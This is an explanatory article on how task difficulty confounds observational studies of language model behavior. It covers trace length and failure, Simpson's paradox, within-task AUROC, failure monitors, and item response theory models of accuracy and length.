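# Task difficulty as a hidden confounder in observational studies of AI model behavior

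## How task difficulty produces misleading correlations

A language model is a computer program that writes text in response to text. To study how a model behaves, researchers give it tasks, record what happens and look for patterns in the records. A task, or item, is one question, problem or assignment, and a run is one attempt by one model at one task. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is called the trace of the run. A model can also work as an agent, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor over many steps. The sequence of its actions and their results is called a trajectory. A behavior is any feature of a run that a researcher measures, such as the length of the trace, the number of tool calls, or whether the model refused. The outcome is the result the researcher uses to judge the run, such as a correct answer, a solved task or a safety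 score.

An observational study of model behavior compares behaviors with outcomes in runs where the researcher did not set the behavior. For example, the researcher might record how long each trace runs, whereas in an experiment they might cut off every trace at a fixed length. Observational data are plentiful and easy to collect. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 trajectories from a public leaderboard, produced by 19 coding agents on the same 500 software-repair tasks. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected their own data, with ten models and 16 traces for each of about 500 mathematics and science questions. Their first analysis was still observational because they did not control trace length.

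Suppose that in such data the long traces fail more often. Perhaps long reasoning does damage, because errors pile up. Or perhaps hard tasks draw out long traces and also end in failure more often, whatever the length of the trace. Feng and colleagues raise the second possibility about their own raw plots: harder questions may require more reasoning and more checking while also having lower accuracy, and this alone can produce a correlation. A causal diagram, in which each arrow means "influences", puts the idea in one line:

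trace length ← task difficulty → failure

Difficulty here means how unlikely the given model is to succeed on the task. It is a confounder because it influences both the model's behavior and the outcome. For example, if harder tasks tend to produce both longer traces and more failures, trace length will correlate with failure even if it has no effect on failure. The same correlation can arise when length does have an effect, so a researcher cannot tell from the correlation alone which is the case.

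### A worked example

An invented example has 200 runs of one model, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones. On the easy tasks, 80 runs are short and 20 are long. On the hard tasks, 20 are short and 80 are long.

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 19 of 20 succeed (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 4 of 20 succeed (20%) | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) |
| All runs pooled | 76 of 100 succeed (76%) | 43 of 100 succeed (43%) |

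Long runs do better than short runs by 5 percentage points on easy tasks and by 10 on hard tasks. But pooling the runs, without holding the task fixed, makes long runs look 33 points worse.

Each pooled rate is a weighted average of the rates on easy and hard tasks, and the weights differ between short and long runs. The pooled rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% for short runs and 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43% for long runs. Short runs have the higher pooled rate mainly because four fifths of them were on easy tasks, compared with one fifth of long runs.

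Task difficulty can produce a correlation between run length and success even when length has no effect. If 80% of short runs but only 20% of long runs are on easy tasks, and the success rate is 90% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones regardless of length, the pooled success rate is 76% for short runs and 34% for long ones.

The remedy in this example is reweighting: give both kinds of run the same mix of tasks and average again. With half easy and half hard tasks, short runs succeed at (90% + 20%) / 2 = 55% and long runs at (95% + 30%) / 2 = 62.5%. The general formula is

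$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{long})) = \sum_{d} P(\text{success} \mid \text{long}, d)\, P(d)$$

where *d* runs over the levels of difficulty and P(*d*) is the share of all tasks at that level. The notation *do*(long) stands for making a run long, as opposed to finding one that happens to be long. The formula gives the effect of length only if difficulty is the sole confounder and the researcher has measured it correctly. Both conditions hold in the table because the example stipulates them.

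Simpson's paradox occurs when an association disappears or reverses after the data are split into groups. It is named after Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described related cases around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a full reversal cannot occur if the grouping variable (here, difficulty) is unrelated to the behavior. It also cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. That rate may not apply to language model runs, because behavior can vary systematically with difficulty. All 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied took more steps on harder tasks, and the link between length and failure in their data reversed within tasks. Even without causing a reversal, difficulty can inflate a real effect or hide one, with no visible sign in the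 pooled data.

### The same problem in medicine

Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades and call it confounding by indication, where the indication is the patient's reason for getting the treatment. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who die more often, so a treatment can look harmful in hospital records even when it saves lives.

*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) goes through the textbook case, a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery cleared 93% of small stones and 73% of large ones, while a less invasive procedure cleared 87% and 69%. Over all patients, however, the less invasive procedure had the higher success rate, 83% to 78%, because doctors had tended to choose it for small stones, which are easier to clear.

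In a more worrying case, the researchers did try to adjust for confounding. Spironolactone is a heart failure drug that cut the death rate of severely ill patients by about 30% in a randomized trial (a hazard ratio of 0.70). In *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data* (2013), Freemantle, Marston and colleagues tried to reproduce that result from general-practice records. They matched patients who took the drug with patients who did not, using many recorded characteristics, and the matches looked close. Yet the patients on spironolactone appeared to die at a substantially higher rate. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that doctors had judged severity partly by signs that were not in the records, so the treated patients were sicker than their matches.

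Confounding can be strong enough to make a helpful treatment look harmful. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated intensive-care studies and set the treatment's true odds ratio for death at 0.6, a clear benefit. When 15% of low-risk patients and 85% of high-risk patients received the treatment, an unadjusted analysis put the odds ratio at 1.6, a clear harm. Weaker confounding, with rates of 30% and 60%, gave 1.0, as if the treatment did nothing. Larger samples did not solve the problem, because they make an estimate more precise without removing its bias. In simulated studies of 10,000 patients, the share that found a significant harm from a harmless treatment climbed quickly to 100% as the severity score used for adjustment became less accurate.

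Trace length corresponds to the treatment and task difficulty to the severity of the illness. Models are easier to study than patients, though, because a researcher can start the same model on the same task as often as the budget allows, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to the starting point and try again without the drug.

### Mediators and colliders

It would be convenient if the lesson were to adjust for everything on record, but some adjustments create the error that they should remove.

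A mediator is a step on the causal path from the behavior to the outcome. In Glymour's example, exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol, so someone who compares only people with equal cholesterol will underestimate the benefit of exercise. Similarly, suppose that long traces help models because they contain more checks of intermediate results. A researcher who adjusts for the number of checks will then find little effect of length, even though length made the checks possible.

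Adjustment can reverse an estimated effect as well as shrink it. Smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight and raises infant mortality, but among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers didn't. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) uses this "birthweight paradox" to show how an automatic adjustment procedure could make maternal smoking appear beneficial.

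A collider is a common effect of two variables, whereas a confounder is a common cause. Adjusting for a collider, or selecting data by it, creates a correlation between its causes even if they are independent. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Once we know that at least one coin shows tails, heads on the first implies tails on the second. This kind of selection affected early research on COVID-19, when health workers and severely ill patients were most likely to be tested. Among those tested, health workers had severe disease less often, so health work appeared to protect against it. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* observes that COVID-19 researchers typically tried to address confounding but seldom addressed colliders.

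Archives of model runs can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a laboratory keeps only the runs that were long or that failed, because its engineers want to inspect those. Out of 100 short and 100 long runs, half of each succeed, so length and success are unrelated. The archive will contain all 100 long runs, half of which succeeded, but only the 50 short runs that failed. In the archive, the success rate will therefore be 50% for long runs and zero for short ones.

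Statistics alone cannot show whether a third variable is a confounder or a mediator. The same numbers from the worked example could describe runs that kept to one approach and runs that wandered between several, instead of easy and hard tasks. If the tasks are all equally hard and length causes the wandering, then wandering is a mediator. Because it is part of the effect of length, the pooled figures of 76% and 43% correctly show that effect, and splitting the table would mislead. Pearl makes the general point that whether to split or pool identical data depends on the causal story behind them.

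Under Pearl's back-door criterion, a variable is the right one to adjust for if the behavior does not influence it and if holding it fixed blocks every path between behavior and outcome that begins with an arrow into the behavior. Task difficulty meets the first condition because it is fixed before the run begins. It may not meet the second. In a study that pools several models, for example, the model is also a common cause, because a stronger model may both write longer traces and succeed more often.

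### Predicting, describing and estimating an effect

Whether a confounder matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Hernán and colleagues sort the uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Counterfactual prediction means estimating what would have happened had things been different, and it includes every estimate of a causal effect.

The pooled comparison in the worked example correctly describes this collection of runs, in which the long ones failed more often. It is also useful for prediction, since an operator who sees only the length of each trace and has to guess which runs failed should suspect the long ones. But that guess depends on the mix of tasks. If the operator's users start to send only hard tasks, long runs will succeed more often than short ones (30% against 20%), and the operator should suspect the short ones instead.

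A correlation that is useful for prediction can be misleading when used to estimate an effect. If the operator took the 43% to be a result of long reasoning and forced every run to be short, success on the whole collection would fall from 59.5% to 55%. Hernán and colleagues give an example of the same error from cardiology, where a previous hospital stay predicts death among heart patients, but this does not mean that keeping patients out of hospital would save lives. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats prediction and effect estimation as mathematically distinct problems, so success at one does not count as success at the other.

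Researchers can check a prediction by testing it on new runs and counting the errors. They can't check a causal estimate from observational data this way, because its accuracy depends on assumptions about the causal diagram that they cannot confirm from the data. Randomization is the best way to avoid most of those assumptions, because randomly assigning which runs are long makes run length independent of task difficulty.

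Researchers who study model behavior disagree about how much they need to do about task difficulty. Some consider the correlations useful as they stand, because much of the work is prediction or description, and a confounder does little harm to a forecast as long as the tasks stay the same. Others think researchers should measure difficulty and adjust for it, for instance with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items together. A third group prefers within-task comparisons, which compare runs only with other runs of the same task, so difficulty cannot differ between them. A fourth holds that a claim about what a behavior does needs an intervention, in which the researcher changes the behavior and checks whether the outcome changes.

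## The case for using the correlations as they stand

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a thousand tasks a day and its engineers have time to check fifty of the results. They want to check the results most likely to be wrong. If long runs fail more often, they should start with the long runs, whether the length causes the failures or hard tasks cause both.

The same reasoning applies to any monitor, meaning a program that watches runs and flags those likely to fail. A signal that works by detecting hard tasks still predicts failure, and removing the influence of difficulty would make the monitor worse at predicting it. Trace length is also easy to measure, because the operator only has to count tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. Measuring difficulty directly may require many runs of each task or an expert's rating.

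### How well length predicts failure

Researchers usually score such a signal by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows what share of the correct answers and what share of the wrong ones an operator would accept at each possible cutoff. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one successful run *a* and one failed run *b* at random. For a signal *S* that should be higher for successful runs,

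$$\text{AUROC}(S) = P(S_a > S_b) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S_a = S_b)$$

This is the probability that the signal ranks the pair correctly, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To use length as the signal, researchers flip its sign so that shorter traces score higher.

The 200 invented runs in the worked example above include 119 successes and 81 failures, which make 9,639 pairs of one success and one failure. In 4,332 of these pairs the successful run is short and the failed one long, and in 4,275 both runs have the same length. The AUROC of shortness as a predictor of success is therefore (4,332 + 4,275 / 2) / 9,639 = 0.67, even though long runs did better at both levels of difficulty.

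Real traces give similar or higher values. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compares trace length with verbalized confidence, the model's own statement of how sure it is. The researchers tested six reasoning models, which have extra training in writing out long traces before they answer. All six descend from the Qwen2.5 family; four have 32 billion parameters and two have 7 billion. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, including medical exams, trivia and graduate-level science.

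For the four larger models, length had an average AUROC of 0.65 to 0.76, depending on the model and the prompt, and verbalized confidence had an average of 0.66 to 0.76. The sum of the two, after rescaling, was the best predictor in 110 of 120 comparisons. Length worked about as well when the prompt asked only for an answer and did not mention confidence. In the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, which did not have the reasoning training, length reached only 0.57 to 0.63.

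Coding agents show the same pattern. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared three agents on two sets of real software bugs, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. They counted every thought, action and result as a step. Failed runs were longer on average for every agent on both sets, by between 12.6% for SWE-agent on Lite (178 steps against 158) and 82.5% for OpenHands on Verified (99 against 54). The researchers suggest that operators could save computation by monitoring runs or stopping them early.

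These are averages, and individual runs vary widely. On Verified, the successful OpenHands runs took between 18 and 295 steps and the failed ones between 24 and 297, so no cutoff separates them. *U-Space* (2026) reports a similar overlap in reasoning traces. The median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark, but length was not enough to judge whether a single answer was correct. This overlap is not a serious objection to a monitor used only to choose which fifty results to check.

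### Whether length is more than a stand-in for difficulty

Devic and colleagues also examined whether difficulty explains why length predicts correctness. They ran one model on 10,000 mathematics questions that another language model had already rated for difficulty. Within each difficulty level, length still predicted correctness better than chance. They concluded that length captures at least some information besides difficulty.

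The check is coarse because it compares different questions within each level, and questions with the same rating can differ greatly in how hard they are for the model being tested. Some of the remaining signal could therefore come from differences in difficulty that the ratings don't capture. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that other measures of difficulty might correlate better with length.

Their other check concerned a quirk of training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, has a model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The original version divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. This could teach a model to write longer answers when it is wrong.

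To test this, the researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and another with Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with Dr. GRPO. The division therefore can't be the whole explanation, although both gains are small.

An operator who only wants to rank results doesn't need either check to succeed. They care more about whether the signal will remain reliable on the tasks their users send.

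### How well the signal carries over to other tasks

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with eight models on five benchmarks, sampling eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across the models. For every model, it was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined. Length was the only signal in the comparison that got worse in all eight models.

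Answer format seems to explain much of the loss. Length scored 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi attributes this to length tracking difficulty across a wide range in open-ended mathematics but varying much less on multiple-choice questions. If this is right, length predicts failure best where it best measures difficulty. On MATH-500, length scored highest for Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training. Length can therefore be a strong signal without such training, although the results of Devic and colleagues might suggest otherwise.

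Length is also a weak signal when a model fails most of the time, so it is least useful to an operator whose agent struggles with most of its tasks. On SuperGPQA, the hardest dataset that Devic and colleagues used, the larger reasoning models answered 39% to 46% of questions correctly, and length predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64.

### Predicting how a particular run will end

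Choosing which results to check means choosing between tasks, but other decisions are between runs of the same task, such as which of eight answers to keep, or whether to abandon an attempt and start again. Difficulty can't help with these decisions because it is the same for every run.

Althoubi found that signals with a high AUROC across problems did almost nothing to help choose between answers to one problem. A common way to choose is to take the most frequent answer. Althoubi tried giving more weight to answers with better confidence scores, using seven methods across the eight models and five benchmarks. Weighting did not significantly improve on a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations. It changed the answer in only 1.5% of cases, and the weighted answer was right in 56.3% of those. Althoubi recommends testing a signal on the decision it is meant to inform.

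Better signals would help here, because reasoning makes some errors harder to outvote. Althoubi ran two of the models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 38% to 51%.

Some researchers hope to judge a run while it is still in progress. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.801 after only 300 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and suggests replacing unpromising traces before they finish. Other studies use probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and report AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95, in some cases from the first four tokens. These results could be taken to mean that a run's outcome is predictable almost from the start.

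Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why a pooled AUROC can't establish this. Suppose task *c* has *s<sub>c</sub>* successful runs and *f<sub>c</sub>* failed ones. Multiplying the total number of successes by the total number of failures gives the number of pairs in the whole dataset. Some of those pairs come from a single task, and their share is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_c s_c f_c}{\left(\sum_c s_c\right)\left(\sum_c f_c\right)}$$

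The AUROC is an average over pairs, so it splits into an average over pairs from the same task and an average over pairs from different tasks:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

The worked example shows how much the two parts can differ. If its easy runs are treated as runs of one task and its hard runs as runs of another, λ is 0.29, and the AUROC of shortness is 0.46 within tasks and 0.76 between them. Their weighted average is the pooled 0.67. Shortness therefore predicts success across all runs, but slightly predicts failure among runs of the same task.

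A score that depends only on the task is the same for every run of that task, so all its within-task pairs are ties and its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. This makes the within-task AUROC a clean test of whether a signal contains anything besides difficulty.

Many studies can't run this test because they have only one run per task. A single run either succeeds or fails, so either *s<sub>c</sub>* or *f<sub>c</sub>* is zero for every task, and λ is zero. The pooled AUROC then consists entirely of comparisons between different tasks, so difficulty alone could have produced it, however high it is.

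Collecting more runs per task makes the within-task part measurable but barely changes its weight in the pooled figure. If a dataset has *N* tasks and half the runs on each task succeed, λ is 1/*N* no matter how many runs each task has, so with 500 tasks, one pair in 500 compares two runs of the same task.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) uses the same split and finds that pairs from different questions make up 99.05% of all pairs on average. One of its measures of certainty, the logit gap, had an AUROC of 0.801 between questions and 0.583 within them. The pooled value of 0.799 alone would not show how poorly the measure distinguishes between two answers to the same question.

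### Testing the early signals

Bulut first tested how high an AUROC difficulty alone can reach. He scored each of 192,315 public runs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 91,573 mathematics problems by the pass rate of the other runs on the same problem. This proxy uses neither the question nor the trace, and for 92% of the problems it is based on only one other run. Its AUROC was 0.873, well inside the published range for probes. The same method reached 0.917 on a set of multiple-choice science questions with 256 runs each.

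He then reconstructed a published probe that had one run per problem and a reported AUROC of 0.84. His data had 256 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on each of 128 mathematics problems, so he could also compare runs of the same problem. He did this for the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, which accounted for 94% of all failures.

| Tokens written so far | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
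|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens the probe reproduced the published result when Bulut pooled the problems, but within problems it did no better than chance. The same was true at all ten positions he tested. The pooled score also fell as the model wrote more, though one would expect it to rise if the probe were tracking the progress of the attempt. Bulut thinks the early hidden states retain information about the question, including its difficulty, and that this information fades as the trace goes on.

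In a separate test, Bulut examined whether early signals improve a prediction that already accounts for the question, using two small models and an analysis fixed in advance. The baseline used only the model's identity, the problem's topic and official difficulty level, and simple statistics of its text, such as length. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on new problems. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.054 to 0.167. That interval includes both zero and a gain large enough to matter, so this test is much weaker evidence than the within-task comparison.

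Bulut found a small signal about individual runs. He trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, which removes most of what identifies the problem. Its AUROC was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32, and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. Probes trained separately for each problem did well on three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens, but those three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed runs were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had sometimes answered without reasoning, so a monitor that flagged long traces would have missed those failures.

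The study's probe results are limited to small models and mathematics problems. Bulut obtained the hidden states by feeding the saved traces through a compressed copy of the original model, whose top choice for the next token matched the saved text about 91% of the time. He does not claim that hidden states never contain information about an attempt, and he notes that the result might differ for larger models or at positions where a model has just written an intermediate answer.

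Some features of a run do help to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers per question and reports a probe whose within-question AUROC was well above chance, though always below its overall AUROC. *ReasonOps* (2026) predicted correctness from the kinds of reasoning step in a trace and reached a within-task AUROC of 0.70 to 0.72. Trace length reached only 0.551 in the same study, so it is a poor choice for comparing attempts at the same task.

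### When a confounded signal is good enough

A signal that mostly reflects difficulty is good enough for ranking results across tasks, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same and nobody optimizes against the signal.

Predicting which runs will fail can save a substantial amount of money, whether the monitor detects a failing attempt or just a hard task. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a small monitor that ends coding runs when they seem likely to fail. The monitor cut the cost per solved task by 4.5% on one set of tasks while keeping 99% of the successful runs, and by up to 31% on a more expensive set.

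The distinction still matters for deciding what to build. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) considers a monitor that stops a coding agent after 20,000 tokens, using a signal that reflects only task difficulty. This monitor filters out hard tasks, but only after the agent has used 20,000 tokens on each. An operator who can estimate difficulty from the task description would do better to filter before the run starts. If the plan is to restart the agent on the same task, knowing that the task is hard gives no reason to expect the new attempt to go better.

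A change in the mix of tasks can make the monitor fail without warning, as in the worked example when users send only hard tasks. Less drastic changes can also make a cutoff unreliable. Althoubi trained a predictor that combined six signals on one family of models, Gemma-3, and applied it to another, Olmo-3. The predictor still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.870 for one trained on Olmo-3. But its calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted and actual chance of being correct, was 3.5 times as large. A rule such as "send an answer to a human if its chance of being right is below 70%" would then flag the wrong number of answers.

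Optimizing for short traces destroys the signal more directly. Suppose the developer notices that long runs fail and trains the agent to keep its traces short. The hard tasks are still hard, but trace length no longer identifies them. In the worked example, if every run is short, all pairs tie and the AUROC of length falls from 0.67 to 0.5, which is no better than chance. The success rate falls as well.

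## The case for measuring difficulty and adjusting for it

To find out whether training for shorter traces would help, a developer needs to compare long and short runs on equally difficult tasks. This was simple in the worked example, where every task was labeled easy or hard. Real tasks rarely come with reliable labels, so researchers have to estimate difficulty, a problem that designers of school and admission tests have worked on for decades.

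This approach works with existing data. Public leaderboards often have only one run per model on each task, which rules out comparing a model's repeated runs of the same task. But many models attempt the same tasks, and their combined results show which tasks are hard.

### Item response theory

The most obvious measure of an item's difficulty is the share of language models that fail it, but that share depends on which models attempted it. If only strong models attempted one item and only weak models attempted another, the two items' failure rates are not comparable. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together.

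The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the language model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

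The same formula is simpler in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The log-odds equal θ − *b*, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every item, easy or hard.

The log-odds scale helps when researchers compare gaps between sets of questions that differ in difficulty. Going from 50% to 60% correct adds 0.4 to the log-odds, whereas going from 85% to 95% adds 1.2, although both are gains of ten percentage points. For this reason, *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) used the Rasch model, which measures in log-odds, to compare how about 80 language models answered questions in English and in 13 other languages. The models did better in English on general questions, but the results were mixed on questions about a local culture. When the paper subtracted the gap between languages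 on general questions from the gap on cultural questions, the local language had a relative advantage on cultural questions in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

Two further parameters make the formula more flexible:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1 - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Discrimination, *a*, is how sharply an item separates strong test takers from weak ones. With *a* = 2 instead of 1, the language model with ability 1 has an 88% chance at difficulty 0 and a 12% chance at difficulty 2. The guessing parameter, *c*, is the chance that a test taker with very low ability still answers correctly. On a four-option multiple-choice question, *c* might be 0.25, which raises the 27% chance above (where *a* = 1) to 45%.

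The Rasch model is often enough for ranking tasks by difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 1,500 programming, mathematics and logic problems from the results of 32 language models. Letting discrimination vary between problems hardly changed their order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the two versions.

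Discrimination also helps find faulty items. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a few mathematics problems with discrimination near or below zero, meaning that stronger language models did no better on them than weaker ones, or did worse. Wrong answer keys and grading errors can cause this.

### Estimating difficulty from a table of results

The data for an IRT model are a table with a row for each language model and a column for each item. A cell contains 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any set of abilities and difficulties, the formula gives the probability of the result in each cell. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole table, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that maximize it.

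For the Rasch model, the best values have a simple property. Let *y<sub>ij</sub>* be the result of language model *j* on item *i*, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* the predicted chance of success. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the ability of model *j* is

$$\sum_i (y_{ij} - p_{ij})$$

The search ends when the predicted number of correct answers equals the actual number, both for each language model and for each item. Two language models that answer the same number of items correctly on the same test therefore receive the same ability estimate, even if they answered different items correctly.

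The table does not determine the zero point of the scale, because the Rasch formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Zhang and colleagues set the zero point by subtracting the average difficulty from all the values after each step of the search, so the average item has a difficulty of 0. An item with a difficulty of 2 is then two units harder than the average item in that collection.

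When discrimination varies, the unit of the scale is arbitrary too. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. A common solution is to set the mean of the abilities to 0 and their variance to 1.

Items that every language model fails have no best-fitting finite difficulty, because a higher value always makes the failures more likely. In Gjølbye and colleagues' data, all 32 models failed 43 of the 500 programming problems and 30 of the 500 mathematics problems on every run. The researchers kept the estimates finite with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible. The results show that these problems are hard, but their exact difficulties come from the prior.

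Larger tables of results give more precise estimates of difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty for six sets of questions using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Each set had been answered by between 4,354 and 5,870 language models. The accuracy of Qwen3 models, which were not used in the estimation, fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. Difficulty estimated from one group of models can therefore predict how others will do, at least on average.

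### Adding the behavior

To estimate what a behavior does at a given difficulty, a researcher can add it to the Rasch model as another term:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{success})}{1 - P(\text{success})} = \theta_j - b_i + \gamma\, x_{ij}$$

Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the behavior of language model *j* on item *i*, such as the logarithm of its trace length. The coefficient γ is the change in the log-odds of success when the behavior increases by one unit and ability and difficulty stay the same. This is a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes with two possible values. The researcher can estimate all the terms at once or insert difficulties from another dataset. (Giving every task its own freely estimated term within the regression is known as using task fixed effects.)

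In the worked example, a logistic regression on length alone would put the odds of success for a long run at 0.24 times those for a short one. Adding a term for difficulty changes the ratio to 1.8. This single ratio covers all tasks, although the true ratio is 2.1 on the easy tasks and 1.7 on the hard ones. If the effect of length differs strongly between easy and hard tasks, a single γ hides the difference, and the researcher needs to add a term for the interaction between length and difficulty.

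Psychologists tried a similar formula on human test takers. *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2005) describes a model that Edward Roskam published in 1987. Roskam's model adds the logarithm of the time spent on an item to the Rasch model with a fixed coefficient of 1, so doubling the time doubles the odds of a correct answer.

Van der Linden argues that the time spent on an item does not measure how fast someone works, because items require different amounts of work. Someone who takes two minutes over a long calculation may be working quickly. Similarly, 5,000 tokens might be a long trace for a grade-school problem but a short one for an olympiad problem. A useful statistical model has to separate the length a task requires from the length typical of the language model.

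### Modeling accuracy and length together

Van der Linden's own model does this with two linked parts. The first is an IRT model with difficulty, discrimination and guessing. The second describes the time *T<sub>ij</sub>* that person *j* spends on item *i*:

$$\ln T_{ij} = \beta_i - \tau_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The time intensity β<sub>i</sub> is how much time the item requires, τ<sub>j</sub> is the person's speed, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is random variation. If an item has a time intensity of 4, with time in seconds, a person with speed 0 typically needs about 55 seconds and a person with speed 0.5 needs about 33.

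A second level of the model describes how these quantities vary together. Able people may tend to be fast or slow, and difficult items may tend to take more time. The key assumption is conditional independence, which means that for a given person and item, the time taken contains no further information about whether the answer is correct. Any correlation between time and correctness in the raw data then comes from differences between people and between items.

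These two sources can produce almost any pattern, which van der Linden connects to Simpson's paradox. His example is an adaptive test, which gives harder items to people who are doing well. Ability and speed were unrelated in the data, yet more able people spent more time on the test because they received more of the harder items, which took longer (difficulty and time intensity correlated at 0.65). He warns that raw correlations between scores and times can be misleading even as descriptions.

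Xu and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, replacing response time with trace length. Their Latency-Response Theory model also assumes conditional independence. In the notation used above, its two parts are

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + b_i), \qquad \ln T_{ij} = \omega_i - \varphi_i\tau_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Rasch model. In this version a higher *b<sub>i</sub>* means an easier item. The term ω<sub>i</sub> is the length that the item demands, and φ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly length on that item depends on the language model's speed. The researchers fixed the variances of ability and speed at 1 and estimated the correlation between them, ρ.

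They fitted the model to results on four sets of competition mathematics problems. They excluded language models that had solved no problems, which left 138, with some counted twice because they were tested with two kinds of prompt. Ability and speed had a strong negative correlation on all four sets, meaning that more able models tended to write longer traces, and the correlation was strongest on the hardest set.

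The length that the problems themselves required also rose with difficulty from set to set, except on the hardest set, AIME25. Xu and colleagues suggest that AIME25 was too hard for many of the models, some of which failed to produce a valid chain of reasoning and gave short, wrong answers.

Differences in model ability therefore make length look helpful in the pooled data, while differences in problem difficulty make it look harmful. The sign of the pooled correlation depends on whether the data vary more in model ability or in problem difficulty.

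Including length also improved the estimates of ability. The average error in predicting answers to held-out questions was 0.183, compared with 0.269 for IRT without length. Length improves the estimates only because it is correlated with ability.

As a side effect, models can rank higher by writing more. On AIME25, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct solved 14 problems with an average trace of 5,922 tokens, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 15 with an average of 5,168. Ordinary IRT ranked the Thinking version higher, but the joint model ranked the Instruct version higher. The joint model's ranking could be reasonable if long traces indicate ability, but a developer could exploit it by making a model more verbose.

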